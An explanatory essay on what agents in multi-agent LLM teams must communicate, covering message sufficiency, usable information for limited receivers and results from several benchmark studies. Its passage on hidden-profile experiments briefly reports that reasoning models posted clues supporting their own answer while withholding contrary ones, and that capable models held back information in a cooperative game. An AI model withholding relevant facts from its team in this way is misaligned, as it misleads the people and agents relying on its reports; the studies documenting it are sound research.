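When the observer is unsure, a message can be sufficient for choosing an action but not for making a forecast. Suppose the observer can't see the casualty but hears a call from behind one of the doors. Half the time the call is clear, and the casualty is in that room with probability 0.9. The other half of the time it is faint, and the probability is only 0.4. In both cases the other three rooms share the rest equally. "The call came from room 3" is enough for the receiver to choose a room, because room 3 is the best choice either way. But a receiver making a forecast from that message can only give room 3 the average probability, 0.65, and its expected log loss is 1.49 bits.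 If the observer also reported whether the call was clear, the loss would fall to 1.27 bits.

A message needs less information to be sufficient for choosing an action than for making a forecast, but it can stop being sufficient when the receiver gains another option. For example, if the receiver can also wait for a second team when the odds are poor, it now needs to know how clear the choice between the original options was.

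### Why Blackwell's order covers every loss function

A message that is sufficient for Y is as good as the evidence itself for every decision about Y, however serious each kind of mistake would be. This follows from the statistician David Blackwell's 1953 theorem comparing two sources of information about the same unknown quantity.

The theorem relies on the idea of a garbling, which *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) defines in modern terms. Source Q is a garbling of source P if someone who sees only P's signals, and not the unknown quantity, can produce signals with the same probabilities as Q's. "West side" is a garbling of "room 1" because anyone who reads the room number can work out the side. A telephone line that changes one room number in ten to another at random also produces a garbling.

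Blackwell proved that every decision-maker does at least as well with P as with Q exactly when Q is a garbling of P. If Q is a garbling of P, a receiver that has P can garble it and then act as it would have acted on Q, so it does at least as well with P whatever the loss function. The converse is harder to prove. If Q is not a garbling of P, then Q is strictly better for some decision with finitely many actions and a bounded loss. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) uses both directions to compare designs for teams of language models.

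Blackwell's comparison leaves many pairs of messages unranked. Suppose one observer reports whether the room number is odd or even, and another reports only whether the casualty is in room 1. The first report carries 1 bit about the location and the second about 0.81. Yet a medic responsible only for room 1 would prefer the second, because it tells them whether the casualty is there, while "odd" leaves a 50% chance. Counting bits therefore can't replace Blackwell's comparison when the decision hasn't been specified.

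The sender makes its message from its evidence, so the message is always a garbling of the evidence. The message is sufficient exactly when the evidence is also a garbling of the message, meaning that someone who has only the message could generate evidence with the right statistical relation to Y. "Room 3" passes this test in the original four-room case, because the receiver can add a wall colour at random and the resulting pair has the same relation to the casualty's location as the real pair. A sender that tosses a coin to choose between "room 3" and "the third room" also passes, because an ideal receiver knows that both mean the same thing.

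### The price of what a message leaves out

Most messages will fall short of strict sufficiency, so it helps to have a measure of how far. Log loss provides one, and the derivation takes four steps:

1. An ideal receiver that has S and M achieves an expected log loss of H(Y|S,M).
2. An ideal decision-maker that has S and all the private evidence achieves H(Y|S,U).
3. The agents write M from U and S, with the help of random draws that have nothing to do with Y. Somebody who already has the evidence learns nothing more about Y from the messages, so H(Y|S,U) = H(Y|S,U,M).
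4. The extra loss is therefore H(Y|S,M) − H(Y|S,U,M), which is the definition of I(Y;U|S,M).

The quantity that is zero for sufficient messages therefore also measures exactly how much an insufficient message loses. A message that reports only the side of the building loses 1 bit. One that leaves out how clear the call was loses 0.21 bits, which is the difference between the unrounded values of 1.49 and 1.27.

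Theorem 8 of Ao and colleagues extends this to every proper scoring rule, meaning every way of scoring forecasts under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its true beliefs. Write π_U for the forecast an ideal decision-maker would make from all the evidence, π_M for the one it would make from the messages, and R for the lowest expected loss in each case. Then

R(M) − R(U) = E[D(π_U, π_M)]

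where D is a measure of distance that belongs to the scoring rule. For log loss, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its average is the conditional mutual information. For the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the forecast probabilities, D is the squared distance between the two forecasts. Reporting only the side of the building turns a forecast of (1, 0, 0, 0) into (½, ½, 0, 0) and so costs 0.5 on the Brier score. Omitting the clarity of the call costs about 0.08.

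If the scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that only the true belief achieves the best expected score, the loss is zero only when the two forecasts always agree. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, so they agree on which messages are sufficient. When a message is only close to sufficient, a standard inequality bounds the extra expected loss in ordinary decisions. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, the bound is √(I/2), where I is the conditional mutual information in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For the report of the side, the bound is 0.59 and the true figure is 0.5. For an observer that names the wrong room once in a hundred times, the bound is 0.18 and the true figure is 0.01, so the bound can be very loose.

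Log loss also adds up along a chain. If agent 1 briefs agent 2, which briefs agent 3, each hand-over adds a conditional mutual information term to the total. None of these terms can be negative, so a later agent without evidence of its own can't restore what an earlier one dropped.

### A ceiling for every team

Ao and colleagues model a team as a network in which messages only travel forward and the last agent acts. The agents receive outside evidence through a signal they all share and through private signals, such as the output of a tool that only one agent has called. Their Proposition 6 states that the team's expected loss is never lower than that of a single ideal decision-maker who sees all these signals. This is because the team's final action depends on Y only through the evidence, so the action is a garbling of the evidence, and a garbling cannot allow a lower expected loss than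 the evidence itself. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) applies the same reasoning to any method of combining several agents' private information into one answer.

However, the ceiling is what an ideal reader could achieve, and no language model is an ideal reader. A team of models may well outperform a single model that has the same evidence without contradicting the proposition, for instance because the single model loses track of a detail in a long prompt. Running a test or querying a database raises the ceiling, because the result is new evidence.

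Their Theorem 7 goes further, but only for teams in which every agent works from the same evidence. If the last agent can receive only a limited number of different messages, finding the best network of agents is the same problem as finding the best way for one encoder to compress the shared evidence into that many messages. For the final decision, a planner, a critic and a reviewer who have all read the same documents amount to one summary of those documents.

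This equivalence does not hold under partial observability. When agents have private signals, none of them sees everything the single encoder would see, and Ao and colleagues note that the problem becomes a team decision of the kind in Witsenhausen's counterexample. Proposition 6 and Theorem 8 still apply to such teams. They give the best achievable outcome and the loss from a given set of messages, but they don't determine which messages separate agents should send.

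### Two truthful reports that leave the question open

When agents can't send all their evidence, sending their honest probabilities is not always enough. It was enough in the earlier example of Alice and Bob because Alice's probability revealed the bit she had seen. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a case where honest probabilities fail completely.

A customer has ordered a cable with one of two types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The ordered and delivered types are independent, with both types equally likely, and the receiver must predict whether they match. Given only what it knows, each agent should put the chance of a match at 50%. If both agents report this probability, the receiver learns nothing about whether the types match, and its log loss is log 2 nats, or 1 bit.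 If they report the connector types instead, the receiver knows the answer and its loss is zero. So I(Y;U|S,M) is log 2 nats when the agents report probabilities and 0 when they report types. The agents that report 50% are truthful and perfectly calibrated, so the loss comes entirely from their choice of what to report.

The example also shows why Theorem 7 needs shared evidence. An encoder that saw both types could send a single bit, "match" or "no match". Two agents who report separately to a third must each send one bit, and neither bit is useful without the other.

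Chu and Shen also give a condition under which honest probabilities are enough. It requires the agents' private observations to be independent of one another once Y and the shared information are fixed. Each agent's odds are then the public odds, based on S alone, multiplied by a factor for its own observation. Multiplying the odds of all n agents counts the public information n times, so the receiver has to divide by the public odds n − 1 times. In logarithms, with logit p standing for log(p/(1 − p)), the rule is

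logit P(Y=1 | S,U) = Σ logit P_i − (n − 1) · logit P(Y=1 | S)

Suppose a machine is faulty with probability ½. Three agents all see the same inspection, which is right 75% of the time, and each also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. If the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent should report an 87.5% probability of a fault. Averaging the reports also gives 87.5%, which is too cautious. Adding up their log odds without the correction gives 99.7%, which is too high because it counts the inspection three times. The corrected rule counts it once and gives the right answer, 97.4%.

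### Three tests with known answers

Chu and Shen tested these results on language models, using tasks for which they could calculate the ideal forecast exactly. They mainly used two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, with a smaller set of runs on Gemma-4-E4B. In one arm of each test, the models reported probabilities and a formula combined them. In the other, the private facts went to a model that read them and made the forecast. (A further task, in which one agent looks up an entry in another agent's table, is about how much a message has to say.)

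The **monitoring** test uses the machine with three sensors and covers all 32 possible patterns of readings. In half of these patterns the inspection is right 75% of the time, and in the other half it is worthless. Probabilities should be sufficient here, and they were. With both Qwen models, the corrected rule reproduced the ideal forecast in every pattern, up to rounding. Its expected log loss was 0.440 nats, the same as for a model that read the sensor values directly. The loss was 0.514 for the plain average and 0.560 for the uncorrected sum.

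The **compatibility** test extends the connector example. One agent knows which connector, capacity and operating temperature an order requires, and the other knows what the product offers. The product is compatible if its connector matches and its capacity and temperature ratings meet the requirements. Chu and Shen used 4 of the 64 combinations for development and tested on the other 60. The corrected rule, using the agents' probabilities, got 44 of the 60 right with each of the three models. When a fixed procedure forwarded the specifications instead, the model reading them got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the loss comes from the format and not from poor estimates. Only 18 of the 64 combinations are compatible, so a receiver that always answered "incompatible" would be right 72% of the time, about as often as the corrected rule.

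The models did less well when they had to choose the facts themselves, speaking in turn under a joint limit of 64 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B got 53 right and Qwen3.5-9B got 50. Every error came from a transcript that lacked a fact Chu and Shen had listed as necessary for the decision, and the same model answered correctly once it had all the facts. The first speaker held three relevant facts, but its instructions limited it to sending two.

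The **sensor-parity** test checks whether the formula also predicts the size of a loss. Two agents each have a noisy sensor reading of a machine's state and one bit of a two-bit code. Whether the two bits are equal is a further clue to the state, but one bit alone is worthless, so the separate probabilities can't reflect the clue. By varying the reliability of the sensors and of the clue, Chu and Shen set the theoretical loss at nine levels. They then measured how much worse the pooled probabilities did than a model that read all the facts. For Qwen3.5-27B, in nats:

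| Sensor reliability | Clue is wrong | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| 70% | 2% | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| 70% | never | 0.541 | 0.541 |
| 80% | 23% | 0.074 | 0.069 |
| 65% | 10% | 0.306 | 0.325 |
| 50% | 9% | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| 50% | never | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The prediction is off by at most 0.020 nats. In the sixth to eighth rows, the full evidence is equally informative, with an ideal loss of 0.300 nats in each, so the differences between these rows can't be due to some tasks being harder than others.

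The identity behind the prediction is a theorem, so the experiment tests whether language models report probabilities and read facts well enough for the theorem to describe them. The larger Qwen model did, but the smaller one did not. In the three equally informative settings, the smaller model's measured loss rose from 0.150 to 0.375 nats while the predicted loss fell from 0.393 to 0.074. These figures exclude its invalid answers. It misjudged its own probabilities and misread complete evidence.

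The models chose facts by number, and a program copied the values into entries such as "E017=1", so none of these messages was free text and none could contain a misleading paraphrase or a vague summary. The tasks were also synthetic, with yes-or-no targets, and the main runs drew only one output per prompt, at temperature zero. The results show that the sufficiency of a message format can be measured when somebody has written down all the probabilities.

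### What agents leave out in conversation

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for testing teams of LLM agents that talk in ordinary language. The tasks adapt the hidden profile, an experiment that psychologists have run on human groups since the 1980s. All members get a set of shared facts that favour a wrong option, and each also gets facts that nobody else has. The team can identify the right option only by putting the private facts together, and nobody tells the members that their information differs.

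In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate people. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies and that the route there crosses a bridge. One agent alone knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and another alone knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. As with the connectors, neither fact helps much with the decision without the other.

Li and colleagues wrote three tasks by hand and adapted five from studies of human groups. GPT-4.1 generated the other 57. Each of these was included only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when they had only their own share and had not yet talked.

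Across 15 models, teams with the facts divided among their agents averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best team, of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents, reached 67.1%, which was 31 points below the same model working alone with all the facts. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the gap was 75 points.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a discussion lacked the decisive facts or the agents ignored them. To find out, Li and colleagues made every agent post all its facts in the first round on 18 of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 teams and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash teams. The agents could evidently use the facts when they had them, so they had failed mainly because they left facts out of their messages. Timing may also have contributed to the improvement, because the facts arrived before any agent had argued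 for an option.

A short protocol that required agents to share facts worked better than an instruction to share them. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 teams told to share all information reached 46.7%, against 73.3% for single agents with all the facts. Under the protocol, for two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the evidence before voting. On the 18 tasks, the protocol raised GPT-4.1 teams from 3.7% to 80.0%, and two Gemini models to 72.7% and 74.3%.

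The shared facts in these tasks are deliberately misleading, and the filter kept only tasks in which they misled GPT-4.1, so the 30.1% does not estimate how often teams fail in everyday work. The shared facts mislead people too. On the three handwritten tasks, human groups reached 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites a review of 65 human studies, which found that groups talk far more about what everyone already knows than about what only one member knows.

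Later experiments suggest that this problem doesn't simply disappear in more capable models. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, ran hidden-profile tasks on nine models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. They split a team's accuracy into two rates: how often the evidence its members shared was enough to determine the answer, and how often the team then got the answer right. The first rate is close to a direct measure of sufficiency. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, scored higher than the reasoning models on the first rate and lower on the second. The reasoning models tended to post clues that supported their own answer and withhold contrary ones. Agents could post only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so the results may differ in free conversation.

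*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports similar behaviour in a game where agents lose nothing by sharing information and every agent is instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. The experimenters automated one side of the communication to distinguish unwillingness from inability, and found that several capable models held information back.

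In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this on real documents, including contracts, company filings, medical papers and program code. For each problem, they looked for a set of pivotal facts that support the right decision only when all of them are present. GPT-5.5 had solved every problem at least once when given all the pivotal facts. Across eight models and 12 document collections, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread across a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in the source documents.

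The 22.9 points only partly reflect insufficient messages, since the team also reaches its decision in a different way and agents sometimes mishandle a complete transcript. But some of the causes plainly lie in what the messages contain. On 53 legal problems, raising the limit per message from 32 to 128 tokens took GPT-5.5 teams from 55.3% to 78.6%, and a limit of 256 brought no further gain. In the finance problems, a coordinator would ask an agent a narrow question and get a narrow answer, even if that agent held nearly all the pivotal facts. Teams without a coordinator, whose members spoke in turn about the whole problem, did better than coordinated teams, and their lead was 15.5 points larger when one agent held nearly everything. The extra 15.5 points shrank to 5.9 when the coordinator's question also listed the topics the agent knew about and asked it to report on each.

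### The target and the probabilities have to come first

In all these tests, someone had decided beforehand what the right answer was and which facts were relevant to it. Chu and Shen specified the joint distribution of evidence and target, and Li and colleagues had an answer key. An open-ended task usually has neither, which is the main obstacle to proving that a free-text message is sufficient.

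A small change in the probabilities can turn an insufficient message into a sufficient one. Suppose each of the two connectors is type A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. An agent that has seen type A now reports a 60% chance of a match, and one that has seen type B reports 40%. An ideal receiver can infer both types from the reports, so the loss falls from log 2 to zero. With a probability of 0.501, the loss would still be zero in theory, but only if the agents reported 50.1% and 49.9% without rounding. Whether such a report is sufficient therefore depends on exact probabilities that nobody knows for most real tasks.

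An analyst using Blackwell's order has to specify the probability of each piece of evidence given each outcome, but not a loss function or the prior odds of the outcomes. For an executor about to edit a file, this would mean knowing how often a certain line appears in an error log when a certain bug is present.

Park and colleagues define sufficiency without probabilities. They call a set of facts decision-sufficient if at least one decision is best in every admissible situation that fits those facts. The analyst must then specify which situations are admissible, and for contracts or code nobody can list them. In practice, they relied on source annotations, worked reasoning towards the known answer, and language models that judged whether the answer was still in doubt after a fact was removed. For code repairs, where many different patches may be correct, they used a looser definition and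 checked it with a limited number of runs.

The decision that a message must support can also change while the agents work. A note that names the faulty file may be sufficient for an executor to decide which file to open, but not to fix the bug.

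## Messages a limited receiver can use

Sufficiency is defined for an ideal receiver, but a language model can have all the evidence it needs for a decision and still decide wrongly.

Transcripts of agent teams suggest that this is common. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts failures by type. In 29 transcripts, an agent had relevant information but did not pass it on clearly. In 156, the agents ignored good evidence or accepted weak reasoning, and in 98 they worked from different interpretations of the task or its terms. The proportions depend on the tasks. On HiddenBench, which scatters decisive facts among the agents, the main problem was that agents did not share them.

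### Information that a particular reader can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, redefined mutual information so that it depends on the reader. They start from a set V of all the ways in which the reader can turn a message into a forecast. The set must let the reader ignore the message: any forecast it could ever make, it can also make whatever the message says. H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V achieves without the message, and H_V(Y|M) is the lowest with it. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

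I_V(M → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|M)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, it can be zero even when the message determines the answer.

Suppose the observer reports which side of the building the casualty is on by sending two digits. Equal digits mean west, different digits mean east, and in either case each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An ideal receiver gets 1 bit about the side, but a receiver that can read only one digit gets 0 bits. If a relay between the observer and this limited receiver reads both digits and sends a single digit, 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, the limited receiver gets the full bit.

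The relay has no evidence of its own, and it shortens the message from 2 bits to 1. It can't raise the Shannon information about the side, which stays at 1 bit, but it raises the usable information from 0 bits to 1. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds nothing for a reader with unlimited computing power but a great deal for everyone else. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same effect for readers that can only form weighted sums. Such readers may get little from a highly nonlinear encoding. So an agent without its own evidence can't restore what an earlier agent dropped, but it can still be useful in the chain.

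Usable information also has a practical advantage over Shannon information, which is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data such as text. Xu and colleagues proved that samples give a good estimate of usable information if V is not too rich and the log losses are bounded. The error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

### Gain minus tax

Xie and colleagues apply a similar idea to an executor that must choose its next step. They call a target Z* action-sufficient if, once the receiver has Z* and its own view, the rest of the sender's information is irrelevant to the best next action. In their experiments, Z* pairs an artifact, such as a file or a tool, with a type of action, such as "edit".

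Their bounded receiver includes more than the model. The prompt template, the parser that reads the output, the context limit and the decoding settings also restrict how the receiver can use a message. Together these determine a class of possible decoders. Let R be the error of the receiver as deployed and R* the error of the best decoder in its class. The value of a message is then

R(without) − R(with) = gain − tax

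where the gain is R*(without) − R*(with), and the tax is the amount by which the message widens the gap between R and R*.

Suppose the best decoder errs in 40% of cases without the message and in 10% with it, a gain of 30 points. The deployed receiver errs in 45% without the message and in 30% with it, a gain of 15 points. The receiver's gap to the best decoder grows from 5 points to 20, so the tax is 15 points. The tax is negative if the message narrows the gap.

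The identity is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. It would be most useful if somebody could measure the gain and the tax separately, but Xie and colleagues have only rough substitutes for them. They used these in a program that decides whether to send nothing, a short message or the full context. On 300 steps, the program reached an accuracy of 0.737 with 1,735 tokens per step, compared with 0.787 and 3,235 tokens for always sending the message. Removing the tax term changed none of the program's choices, while removing the gain term made it send nothing every time and lowered its accuracy to 0.650.

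The same accounting applies when comparing a short message with the full context it came from. Under log loss, the short message's advantage is the tax it saves, minus the relevant information it omits, minus a "decoder mismatch". The mismatch is positive if the message is harder for the receiver's class to use than the raw context. It can be large even for a sufficient message, which omits nothing relevant.

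### A sufficient code with an error near one half

Xie and colleagues call a message M a proper Bayes-sufficient compression of the context C if it meets two conditions, with X standing for the receiver's own view:

- I(Z*; C | X, M) = 0, so the message is sufficient for the target.
- H(M) ≤ α · H(C) for some α below 1, so the message is really smaller than the context and not just a copy in another notation.

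Their Theorem 3 states that for any such α and any ε > 0, there is a task, a compression of this kind and a class of receivers for which the error is zero with the raw context but at least ½ − ε with the message.

The proof can be worked through with eight rooms along a corridor, numbered 0 to 7 from west to east. The casualty is equally likely to be in any of them, and the walls have one of eight equally likely colours. The receiver only has to choose a staircase, west for rooms 0 to 3 and east for rooms 4 to 7. It can only compare the number it reads with a single threshold, going west if the number is below the threshold and east otherwise.

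The raw context consists of the room number and the colour, 6 bits in all. With a threshold between 3 and 4, the receiver is never wrong. But suppose the observer leaves out the colour and replaces the room number with a code. Rooms 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 2, 4 and 6, and rooms 4, 5, 6 and 7 become 1, 3, 5 and 7. The message has 3 bits, half as many as the context, and each code stands for exactly one room, so an ideal receiver loses nothing. In the order of the codes, the situation looks like this:

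| Code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Right staircase | west | east | west | east | west | east | west | east |

No single threshold separates west from east any more. One of the best rules is to go west only for code 0, which is wrong for codes 2, 4 and 6. Every other threshold is wrong for at least three codes, so the lowest possible error is 3/8. With 2m rooms, the lowest error is (m − 1)/2m, which is 0.49 for 100 rooms, close to the 0.5 of a coin toss. In the eight-room case, the raw context gives this receiver 1 bit of usable information about the staircase, while the code gives it about 0.14 bits, even if the receiver can assign any probability to each side of the threshold.

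Xie and colleagues therefore propose a further requirement, receiver compatibility. A sufficient compression is κ-compatible with a class of receivers if the lowest log loss the class can achieve with the message is at most κ higher than with the raw context. One could try to establish this for free text, but only for a stated class of receivers.

### Three places to lose information

A wrong action after a message may be the fault of either agent. Xie and colleagues split the total loss into three parts, using the information that each stage carries about the target Z*:

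- **Externalisation** is what the context contains but the message doesn't.
- **Absorption** is what the message contains but the receiver's internal picture of the target doesn't.
- **Action closure** is what this internal picture contains but the action doesn't reflect.

If the context carries 2 bits about the target, the message 1.5, the internal picture 1.2 and the action 0.7, the losses at each step are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5 bits. These losses are never negative and always add up to the total loss, here 1.3 bits. The proof assumes that the receiver first forms a picture of the target and then acts only on that picture and its own view. A language model may not work that way, and the researchers don't observe the picture in their experiments, so they classify failures by the output. If the output names the wrong file, they count it as missing content. If it names the right file but the wrong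 action, they count it as a closure failure.

To isolate the receiver's share, they store a sender's messages and replay them to different receivers. The externalisation loss is then the same for all of them, so differences must come from absorption or closure. On ContextBench, a test of finding the relevant code in a repository, they replayed messages from DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Receiver | Right file | Right file and action |
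|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| GLM-5 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.613 | 0.036 |

The two columns don't always cover exactly the same steps. GLM-5 found the right file about as often as Qwen3.5-9B, but its action matched the expected one much less often. Faulty parsing doesn't explain this, since a more permissive parser changed the share of valid outputs by at most 0.2 points in a separate replay of messages from GPT-5.4.

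However, the expected action is debatable. In one case, the message told the receiver, GLM-5, to edit a file in Astropy, an astronomy library. GLM-5 chose to read the existing code first, as many programmers would, but the scoring counts this as an error because the label for that step was "edit". The closure figures therefore measure disagreement with a label at one step and don't show that the repair would have failed.

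### Benchmarks where messages helped and hurt

In the main experiments, Xie and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B as the receiver. It acted with no message, with the sender's full context, or with a message of at most 128 tokens from the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. In a "matched" condition, Qwen3.5-9B also wrote the messages. A step counted as correct if both the artifact and the action matched an acceptable answer.

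| Benchmark | Steps | No message | Full context | Message from 80B | Message from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench | 480 | 0.633 | 0.294 | 0.775 | 0.565 |
| RepoBench (code completion) | 480 | 0.642 | 0.823 | 0.833 | 0.746 |
| ToolSandbox (tool use) | 72 | 0.889 | 0.903 | 0.653 | 0.917 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 72 | 0.139 | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| BFCL (function calls) | 100 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.910 |

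The ContextBench result held on a larger set of 2,390 steps, where the message improved accuracy by 17.1 points, with a 95% interval from 14.2 to 20.1. The fall to 0.294 with the full context is more surprising, because the full context is sufficient by construction. Overlong prompts don't explain the fall. On 100 steps where every condition stayed within 8,192 input tokens, accuracy was still 0.280 with the full context and 0.610 with no message.

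On ToolSandbox, the 80B model's messages reduced the number of correct steps from 64 to 47. This drop is not clear evidence of Theorem 3, because some of the messages were wrong. In one task, a user asks for the current temperature. Without a message, the receiver correctly chose the weather tool. The sender wrote that the tool had already run and that the next step was to read the messages, and the receiver followed this instruction. The message was not sufficient, so the case is an example of a receiver trusting a bad message too much, rather than of Theorem 3.

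The matched rows show that a stronger sender isn't always better. The smaller sender's messages were worse than no messages on ContextBench and slightly better than none on ToolSandbox. Xie and colleagues prove that if the benefit of a stronger sender changes sign only once as the receiver's need for information grows, there is a single point at which upgrading starts to help. Across 41 combinations of models and benchmarks, they estimate that this point falls where the receiver's accuracy without messages is about 0.63 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.71), and upgrades tended to help receivers below that level. τ-bench doesn't fit the pattern, because the stronger sender did no better than the weaker one even though the receiver was right only 14% of the time on its own.

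The sixth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, tests software repair. Accuracy was 0.521 with messages from a larger coding model and zero in the matched condition. However, the message field was mostly empty in the matched condition, so the gap is weak evidence about the quality of the smaller model's messages.

### A complete table that the reader misread

The lookup test by Chu and Shen comes closer to isolating a receiver's failure to use information it has been given. One agent knows an error code, and another holds a table that shows whether the machine needs service for each of 1,024 codes. A program wrote the table in hexadecimal, with four yes-or-no entries per digit, and delivered the whole table with the code in 233 to 251 tokens. To look up the 700th entry, the receiver must find the 175th digit and convert it into four bits.

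Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 cases correctly when it could use up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and two of its three errors were confident. With identical prompts and a limit of 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly. The messages were therefore sufficient in both runs, but their usefulness depended on how much computation the reader could use. With only 25 cases, the size of the effect is uncertain.

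Delivering more text doesn't always deliver more usable information. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,620 tests in which teams of 2 to 100 agents compute an answer, such as a maximum or a sorted list, from data divided among them. The best of three open models succeeded in 36.9% of cases. They conclude from the gap between partly correct and fully correct answers that agents often collect enough information but fail to combine it. On the easiest tasks, the best model scored 88% for partial correctness and 62% for success. But an answer can also be nearly right because one agent's data never arrived, so the gap distinguishes failures to collect information from failures to combine it less clearly than Chu and Shen's test does.

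### Is the receiver in the theorem too rigid?

Theorem 3 may prove little about language models, because its receiver can do almost nothing. A receiver would decode the eight-room message perfectly if it could check whether a number is odd, look up the codes in a table, or use seven thresholds. The theorem proves that a message and a receiver can be badly matched, but it does not establish how often this will happen with a given model.

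The objection is right about this construction, but a more capable receiver still faces the general problem. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks random to any polynomial-time algorithm that lacks the key. (This relies on standard but unproved cryptographic assumptions.) An observer could likewise encrypt the room number with a public key, adding random padding so that the receiver can't encrypt every room number and compare the results with the message. The message is still sufficient, because the encrypted text determines the room and a receiver with unlimited computation could recover it. But any realistic receiver without the private key would have to guess.

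Agents on the same team have no reason to encrypt their messages, though. For ordinary text, it is more useful to know how much wording matters when the content stays the same. Xie and colleagues tested this by replacing standard field names and action words with indirect labels. In their illustration, the field "action_type" with the value "edit" becomes "f1" with the value "A2". Accuracy fell by 13.5 points on τ-bench, 6 on ContextBench and 3.5 on ToolSandbox, and didn't change on BFCL. These losses are far smaller than an error of one half.

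Receivers can also misinterpret natural instructions. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, distinguish between doing the wrong task and doing the right task badly. If the question is "Who designed this building?", answering with a profession is doing the wrong task, while naming the wrong person is doing the right task badly. Each receiver read a message and was asked whether it matched the intended task, a similar one, or "none of these/unclear". Error rates differed between models, and the ranking of the models changed from one dataset to another.

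Knowing who will read a message may therefore help, but only if it changes what the sender should write. Suppose wording A misleads each of two equally likely receivers 10% of the time, while wording B never misleads the first but misleads the second 30% of the time. A sender that doesn't know which receiver it has should choose A, for an error of 10%. One that does know can send B to the first and A to the second, for an average error of 5%. If A were better for both, knowing the receiver wouldn't help, and Yang and colleagues prove that this holds in general. In their experiments, rewriting messages according to predicted risk reduced errors by 44%, mostly through a repair that helped every receiver, so much of the problem was unclear wording rather than a quirk of one model. They ask about the task in a separate call, so their test doesn't directly show how a model reads the message while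 carrying out the task.

### What stronger models and more reasoning would change

Xu and colleagues proved that enlarging the set V never raises the lowest achievable loss. A model that reasons for longer can carry out more kinds of computation, so the lowest loss it could achieve with a message should fall or stay the same. But the deployed receiver may not reach that minimum, and the gap, which Xie and colleagues count towards the tax, can grow.

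Their results with OpenAI models were mixed. On ContextBench, the full context raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 0.600 to 0.777, but a short message from another copy of GPT-5.4 raised it further, to 0.853. For o3, a reasoning model, accuracy fell from 0.223 to 0.133 with the full context. In 41 of the 52 cases where the context turned a correct step into an incorrect one, o3 still named the right file but chose a different action from the label, so the question about the scoring applies here too.

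More reasoning cannot supply facts that a message left out. Chu and Shen tested the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on a lookup task where only part of the table fitted into the message. It answered 40 of 50 cases correctly with an allowance of 4,096 tokens, and the same number with 8,192. A stronger receiver makes better use of what a message contains, but it cannot restore evidence that the message omits. Any measurement of that use applies only to the receiver tested. If an operator changes the model, the prompt or the parser, the message may stay sufficient, but someone has to test again whether the receiver can use it.

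## Minimality: how much a message has to say

A sender can always make its message sufficient by forwarding everything it has seen. To prove that a message is also minimal, an analyst has to identify which parts of the evidence the receiver does not need.

### Grouping evidence by what it implies

A minimal sufficient statistic is a sufficient summary of the evidence that can be computed from any other sufficient summary. When the evidence can take only finitely many values, an analyst can construct one by putting two values in the same group exactly when they lead to the same ideal forecast, p(y | x), where x is the value of the evidence and y is the target. The statistic is the label of the group that contains the observed value. Merging two groups would lose information about the target, while splitting a group would keep a distinction that isn't needed to forecast it.

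In the four-room case, the observer can see any of 32 combinations of room and wall colour, which would take 5 bits to report in full. The forecast depends only on which of the four rooms the casualty is in, so the message needs only 2 bits. If the receiver can already see which side of the building the casualty is on, 1 bit is enough, because the observer only has to say whether the room number is odd or even.

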